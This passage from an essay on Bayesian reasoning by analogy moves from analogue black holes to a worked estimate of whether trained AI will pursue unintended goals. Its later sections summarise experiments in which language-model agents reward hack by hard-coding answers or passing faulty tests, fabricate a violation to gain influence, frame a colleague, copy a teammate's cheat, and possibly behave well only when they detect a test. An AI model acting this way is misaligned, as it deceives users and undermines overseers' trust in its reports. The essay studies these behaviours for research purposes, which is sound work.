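Nappo and Cangiotti reply more directly in *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022). When Galileo inferred from patterns of light that the Moon has mountains, he assumed that light behaves there as it does on Earth, which he could not check independently. His argument was circular in the sense that Crowther and colleagues object to, yet the patterns surely gave his conclusion some support. Nappo and Cangiotti conclude that such an assumption ruins a deductive proof but not necessarily an argument about what is probable.

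They also state conditions under which evidence S from one system supports a conclusion H about another through a bridge G:

- G has a probability above 0 and below 1, and so do S and H.
- H is more probable if G is true.
- S is more probable if G is true than if it is false.
- Once we know whether G is true, S doesn't count against H.

If all four hold, S raises the probability of H, though perhaps only slightly. Nappo and Cangiotti grant that Galileo reasoned from a similar effect to a similar cause, while the reasoning from the fluid experiments goes from a similar cause to a similar effect. Drug researchers also reason from cause to effect when they infer from mice to people.

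*On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) compares the black hole argument to how physicists study the insides of stars, which nobody can visit, using nuclear reactions in particle accelerators on Earth. The two inferences have much the same form, except that the accelerator and the star involve the same type of process, while a fluid and a black hole are different types of thing. This difference supports Crowther and colleagues more than the comparison suggests, because physicists have much better evidence that nuclear reactions work the same way everywhere than that fluids and black holes radiate alike.

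Crowther and colleagues are right that the link between X and M needs support from outside the analogies. That support is easier to get for AI than for black holes. Developers can experiment on today's AI systems to check whether they contain the mechanism that a bridging principle describes, although they can't yet do this with systems far more capable than people.

### How much the starting probabilities matter

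Even if the reasoning isn't circular, the result may depend mostly on the starting probabilities. The next table uses the same inputs as before, 0.7 if the principle is true and 0.3 if it is false, with four independent past cases that each support the principle with a ratio of 2. Only the principle's starting probability changes.

| Starting probability of the principle | Claim about AI, before | Claim about AI, after |
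|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 36% |
| 10% | 34% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 66% | 70% |

The same four cases add 22 percentage points for someone who starts at 10%, but only about 5 for someone who starts at 1%. A firm believer also gains little, because she started close to 100%.

The answer also depends on how strongly the principle affects the probability of the claim about AI. If the principle starts at 50%, and the claim has a probability of 0.9 if the principle is true and 0.1 if it is false, the four cases raise the claim from 50% to 85%. If those two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the cases raise it only to 54%. If they are equal, the cases don't change the claim's probability.

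In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), two of the critics who made the circularity objection, examine how physicists handle this problem when studying gravitational waves, the ripples in space that reach Earth after two black holes merge. To work out the black holes' masses and spins, physicists must first assume which values are likely. Early on, they used default assumptions, tested how much these affected the results and reported where they mattered. As they detected more mergers, they could base their assumptions on the whole collection of detections.

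For one merger, the default assumptions seemed to rule out a net spin of zero along the orbit, but assumptions based on the collection allowed it. They also lowered the estimated mass of the larger black hole from 45 to 38 times that of the Sun.

Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude that a large rise in probability isn't enough to confirm a claim. If the rise depends heavily on the starting assumptions, physicists need to be confident in those assumptions. Otherwise they treat the result as a reason to gather more data. On this view, the fluid experiments don't confirm that black holes radiate, because the theoretical arguments for X are open to dispute. Nappo and Cangiotti also object to how Dardashti and colleagues put the probability of X above 50%. The main argument for X shows only that it holds under certain conditions, and nobody knows whether black holes meet them.

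The philosopher Grace Field takes a position between the two sides. According to Linnemann and Wüthrich, she accepts that fluid experiments could give Hawking's prediction some support but denies that the support could be strong. Any support would first require an argument for X based on enough observation. A summary of her work in *Annotated bibliography* (2023) also stresses that the value of such experiments depends on empirical evidence.

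Linnemann and Wüthrich answer with a dilemma. If the link between X and black holes rests on speculative theory, nobody can be confident enough in it. If it rests on a well-tested theory of black holes, we could already use that theory to work out whether they radiate, and the fluid experiments would add nothing. They say Field is pessimistic about finding a third possibility and has shown only that one is conceivable.

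The second half of the dilemma is right about extreme cases. If research on AI made a claim 95% probable with the bridging principle and 90% probable without it, and the principle started at 50%, no number of analogies could add more than 2.5 points to the claim's probability. But experiments on current AI systems might leave the claim far from settled, justifying probabilities of, say, 70% with the principle and 30% without it. Past cases could then change the claim's probability substantially.

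Someone who argues from analogies can repeat the calculation with different starting assumptions, as physicists do. If the principle's starting probability could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the other inputs are as in the table, four independent cases would bring the probability of the claim about AI to between 56% and 68%. Reporting only 68% would hide how much the result depends on the assumptions of the person doing the calculation.

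## A worked case: whether trained AI will pursue unintended goals

The analogies are most useful for judging whether AI will end up with goals its makers did not intend, which researchers can now also test on AI models. The claim is that AI trained on a measurable stand-in for what its makers want will, in new conditions, pursue something they did not intend. The experimental results below are real, but every probability and likelihood ratio for the claim is illustrative.

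### Making the claim precise

A stand-in is something developers can score in place of what they want. For example, they may want a program that works but score it on whether it passes a set of tests. New conditions are any that differ from training in ways that could change what the system does. To pursue something is to work toward it competently, so a system that gets confused doesn't count. The claim is about typical future systems that are considerably more capable than today's. It could be true even if most of the unintended goals were harmless.

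The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways trained AI could come to pursue unintended goals. In goal misspecification, the score used in training is an imperfect match for what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but the answers were no more accurate. In goal misgeneralization, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Better scoring would help with misspecification, and more varied training would help with misgeneralization.

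The bridging principle is that when someone selects or rewards a learner using a proxy for the intended goal, the learner tends to pursue a different goal once conditions change. Few past cases combine a learner, a proxy and a change of conditions.

### Giving each analogy a ratio

Suppose a reader gives the claim a probability of 30% before considering the analogies or the experiments. She then gives each analogy the ratio it would have on its own.

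| Source | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 2 | Selection favored reproduction, but people want many other things and use contraception. |
| Animal training | 1.3 | The Brelands' chickens chased the ball once their cage was gone, but the Brelands trained thousands of animals well enough to run a business. |
| Corporations | 1.3 | Organizations that reward a measure often get more of the measure and less of what they wanted. |
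| Colonization | 1 | Nobody in Mexico trained Cortés. |
| Well-bred dogs | 0.7 | Breeders selected dogs for good behavior and often got it. |

The corporation analogy gave no evidence on whether training leaves unintended goals, but it gets a ratio slightly above 1 here because this claim is about stand-ins, which organizations use all the time. Heylighen gives the example of judging scientists by how many papers they publish, which encourages them to publish redundant or preliminary results. But the scientists pursue the measure while someone still rewards them for it, so their behavior is weak evidence about what a learner does in new conditions.

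The ratio for dogs is below 1 because breeding has measurably improved behavior. *Holding back the genes* reports that inherited differences account for about 44% of the variation in guide dogs' training success, and that breeding programs have used such estimates to raise their success rates. The ratio isn't far below 1, because breeders have less control than the successful dogs alone would suggest. According to *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models*, 50% to 70% of candidates for working roles often fail to meet the standard, mostly because of behavior or temperament. Trainers don't identify many of these dogs until they are one to two years old. The failures don't support the claim, since a dog that is too nervous to work in traffic isn't pursuing an unintended goal. But they weaken the evidence that the successful dogs provide against it.

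### Why the same ratios can give 50% or 37.5%

A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. If the reader treats the five results as conditionally independent, she multiplies all the ratios:

3/7 × 2 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1 × 0.7 ≈ 1.01.

Her probability for the claim rises to about 50%. Now suppose she decides that evolution, animal training and corporations amount to one piece of evidence. She counts them once, at the strongest of their three ratios:

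3/7 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.6.

Her probability is then 37.5%, so all the analogies together have raised it by less than 8 percentage points.

The gap comes from a single judgment about how far inherited drives explain all three supporting cases. For someone who blames those drives, which chickens and scientists also have, the two ratios of 1.3 add almost nothing. Someone who thinks counting papers fails because a count leaves out quality, regardless of scientists' inherited drives, would still give the corporate case most of its weight.

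| How the reader counts | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All five results are independent. | 2.37 | 50% |
| Animal training and corporations keep about half their weight, at 1.14 each. | 1.82 | 44% |
| The three supporting analogies count once. | 1.4 | 37.5% |
| The supporting analogies are independent, and she leaves out the dogs. | 3.38 | 59% |
| The three supporting analogies count once, and she leaves out the dogs. | 2 | 46% |

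The middle of this range is probably the most reasonable, since animal training overlaps heavily with evolution and corporations overlap less. Looking for opposing cases matters nearly as much as accounting for overlap. A reader who counted the supporting analogies once but never looked for a case against them would reach 46%, close to the 50% she would get by including the dogs but ignoring the overlap.

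### Models that learn to cheat

Another analogy would do little to settle the matter, because it would probably have some of the same flaws. Experiments on AI models have different flaws, since the models have no evolved drives and researchers can repeat a training run with one thing changed, which nobody can do with evolution.

Many of these experiments concern reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the language model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model's instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end.

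Jose and Stastny then tested the model in situations unrelated to coding. In one, it played a trading assistant that would gain influence if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could fabricate a violation. Across a range of these tests, models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than before. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such change, and neither did training on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed. This comparison is valuable because it shows what happens without the supposed cause, which people who argue by analogy to pigs and companies can rarely do.

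The damage also depended on how the researchers described cheating. When the training instructions called it acceptable, the model still cheated, but its behavior elsewhere stayed close to that of models that hadn't learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning, but its answers poorly predicted how later training would affect it. After it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misaligned behavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents.

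This was one model trained on one set of problems, and other models have given less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce a 2025 study in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. When given hints about how to cheat, all four of their open models learned to cheat under most settings. But in the four runs with the most flagrant misbehavior, misalignment rates averaged only 4.0% to 6.4% across the tests. In a different setup, one small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, while in another setup the largest model's misalignment rate fell. It was therefore much easier to predict that the models would learn to exploit a flawed score than to predict what else they would learn from doing so.

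### The same model in different conditions

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined how conditions after training affect cheating. In 17 experiments, 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems, most of which had a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and agents could report the fault instead.

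Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that an automatic check had accepted the result. Of those that then moved on to a new problem with no cheat in view, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. Drawing attention to the stand-in was enough to increase cheating. After reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read this.

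These results fit the claim's prediction about new conditions, but the models' internal settings stayed fixed throughout, so the experiments show what can bring out a tendency to cheat, not how training creates one. The tendency also isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over a new problem with only the previous agent's notes, seeing an earlier cheat made little difference (39% cheated, compared with 32% without seeing one).

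### Preferences that nobody trained

Language models have long and complicated training histories, so it is hard to trace where a preference came from. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used much simpler agents, which learned to find an object such as a red cross in a maze. Most of the agents were then trained again with another object. The researchers put 108 agents in mazes with two objects each. They used 276 combinations of objects, some with shapes and a color the agents had never seen.

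Although their training didn't teach them how to choose, the agents had consistent preferences. A score for each object correctly predicted about 90% of the time which of two an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than color. Preferences from the first round also persisted through the second, even for features that were no longer part of the goal, much as the pigs' rooting persisted through their training.

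This is good evidence that a trained agent can carry coherent preferences into new conditions, but weaker evidence that those preferences will be unintended. If an agent is trained to find a red cross and later picks a blue cross over a red ring, it has not clearly gone wrong, because nobody had decided which it should pick.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show how a high training score can conceal a failure elsewhere. They first taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Then they rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on questions labeled B, although only the labels differed. The reward had favored answering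 as Alice, so the model also learned to refuse questions labeled B, as she did.

More generally, if a model contains several ways of behaving, reward strengthens whichever scores best in training, whatever it does elsewhere. But the researchers built this failure into the model on purpose and don't expect natural failures to look much like it. Their result shows that such a failure is possible, so its likelihood ratio for a claim about the typical system should be close to 1.

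### Training that worked as intended

The best evidence against the claim comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations independent of the new training data and significantly worse on three. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

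In another run, all the new conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding problems rose from about 14% to 40%, a large gain but still far from perfect. When the researchers used the same varied conversations as in the main run but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so the difference came from what they rewarded. That reward was a measurable stand-in for what developers want, based on written criteria for a good response, so training on a stand-in can produce roughly the intended behavior in new conditions.

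Some of the improvement may have come from caution, since the new model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations and the other model refused 13.2%. But the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused. It may also have behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. Jagadeesh and colleagues can't rule this out, though the model also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real use.

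In a related method, alignment midtraining, developers train a model on documents about how it should behave, before its final training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that this helped in favorable conditions but carried over inconsistently to behavior that the researchers could not demonstrate directly. Small amounts of conflicting training data could later override what the model had learned. Most of these experiments used one fairly simple setting, so they show that the method is fragile but not how often it would fail in practice.

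### Turning the experiments into a ratio

Suppose two readers start from the 37.5% probability, or odds of 0.6, that the analogies left them with. The first is most impressed by how readily models learned to cheat and how badly some behaved afterward. She might judge that results like these had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, a ratio of 3. The second thinks OpenAI's study is closest to how developers will train future systems, so she might put the chances at 30% and 60%, a ratio of 0.5.

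| Ratio for the experiments | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 23% |

The two readers now differ by about 41 percentage points, whereas the dispute over whether to count the analogies separately made a difference of only about 13. Someone who wants a better estimate should therefore spend time on the experiments before refining the ratio for pigs.

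She should also give the experiments a single combined ratio, because they overlap. Vaid used problems from the benchmark ImpossibleBench, and so did Jose and Stastny, who also adapted two of their tests for wider misalignment from the Anthropic study and from Golechha and colleagues. A flaw in the benchmark or the tests could affect several results. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a striking failure than a training run in which nothing went wrong, while OpenAI has an interest in showing that its training works.

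A ratio modestly above 1, such as 1.5, seems fairer than 3 or 0.5. There is strong evidence that models learn to exploit a flawed score. But the claim also requires unintended behavior to carry over into new conditions, and the results on that point are mixed.

### What the experiments leave open

The experiments test the bridging principle on AI models, but they can't show whether later systems will resemble current ones. Golechha and colleagues compare their models to the organisms that biologists study to learn about other organisms, but point out that biologists have access to the organisms they ultimately care about. Nobody yet knows what the most dangerous future AI systems will look like.

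This doubt weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose the first reader thinks there is a 50% chance that present models are a good guide to later ones. If they are, she keeps her figures of 60% and 20%. If they aren't, the experimental results had a 40% chance of appearing whether or not the claim is true. The ratio becomes

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 1.67.

Her probability for the claim is now 50% instead of 64%. The same doubt would move the second reader's ratio of 0.5 closer to 1, so it is not a reason to discount only the alarming results. Later systems could also differ in either direction. They might better understand what their developers want, or be better at recognizing when they are being tested.

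Better testing can solve only part of this problem. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose treating alignment as the question of whether a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet ones it hasn't encountered. They work out how much independent evaluation would give rigorous evidence of this across the requirements developers have represented. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want, and when learning will extend to unseen ones.

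### Signs of a badly done triangulation

Lawlor and colleagues set minimum criteria for triangulation in epidemiology, and an argument from analogies that doesn't meet them is also suspect. The approaches being compared must have unrelated sources of bias, and researchers must identify those biases and, where possible, the direction of each. Ideally, some biases run in opposite directions, so that bias can't easily explain why the results agree. Applying several statistical techniques to one dataset doesn't qualify, since they all share its measurement errors. Similarly, someone who describes human evolution as a search, an optimizer and a training run still has only one piece of evidence.

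Treur and colleagues add that researchers mostly plan triangulation in advance, choosing approaches that complement each other. Analogies collected after the conclusion are therefore a warning sign. Other signs of trouble are easy to spot:

- The claim changes from case to case, so that an argument about trained goals ends up counting Cortés, whom nobody trained.
- Evidence that something can happen turns into a conclusion that it will.
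- Every case supports the writer's view, and she doesn't explain how she found them.
- She rejects dissenting cases for flaws that she overlooks in the supporting ones.
- She admits that each analogy is imperfect but never asks whether one flaw could explain why they agree.
- A tenth analogy raises her confidence as much as the first did.
- She can't say what would count against her bridging principle, or why it should apply to AI.
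- She cites experiments on AI models when they support her and calls the models unrepresentative when they don't.
- She reports one probability without giving her starting point or the range that other reasonable inputs would produce.

The reader who started at 30% would fail some of these tests. She took her supporting analogies from the famous ones people already use to argue about AI, and she considered only one dissenting case. Her starting point was also a guess. With the same analogies and the same allowance for overlap, she would have reached 13% if she had started at 10%, and 58% if she had started at 50%.
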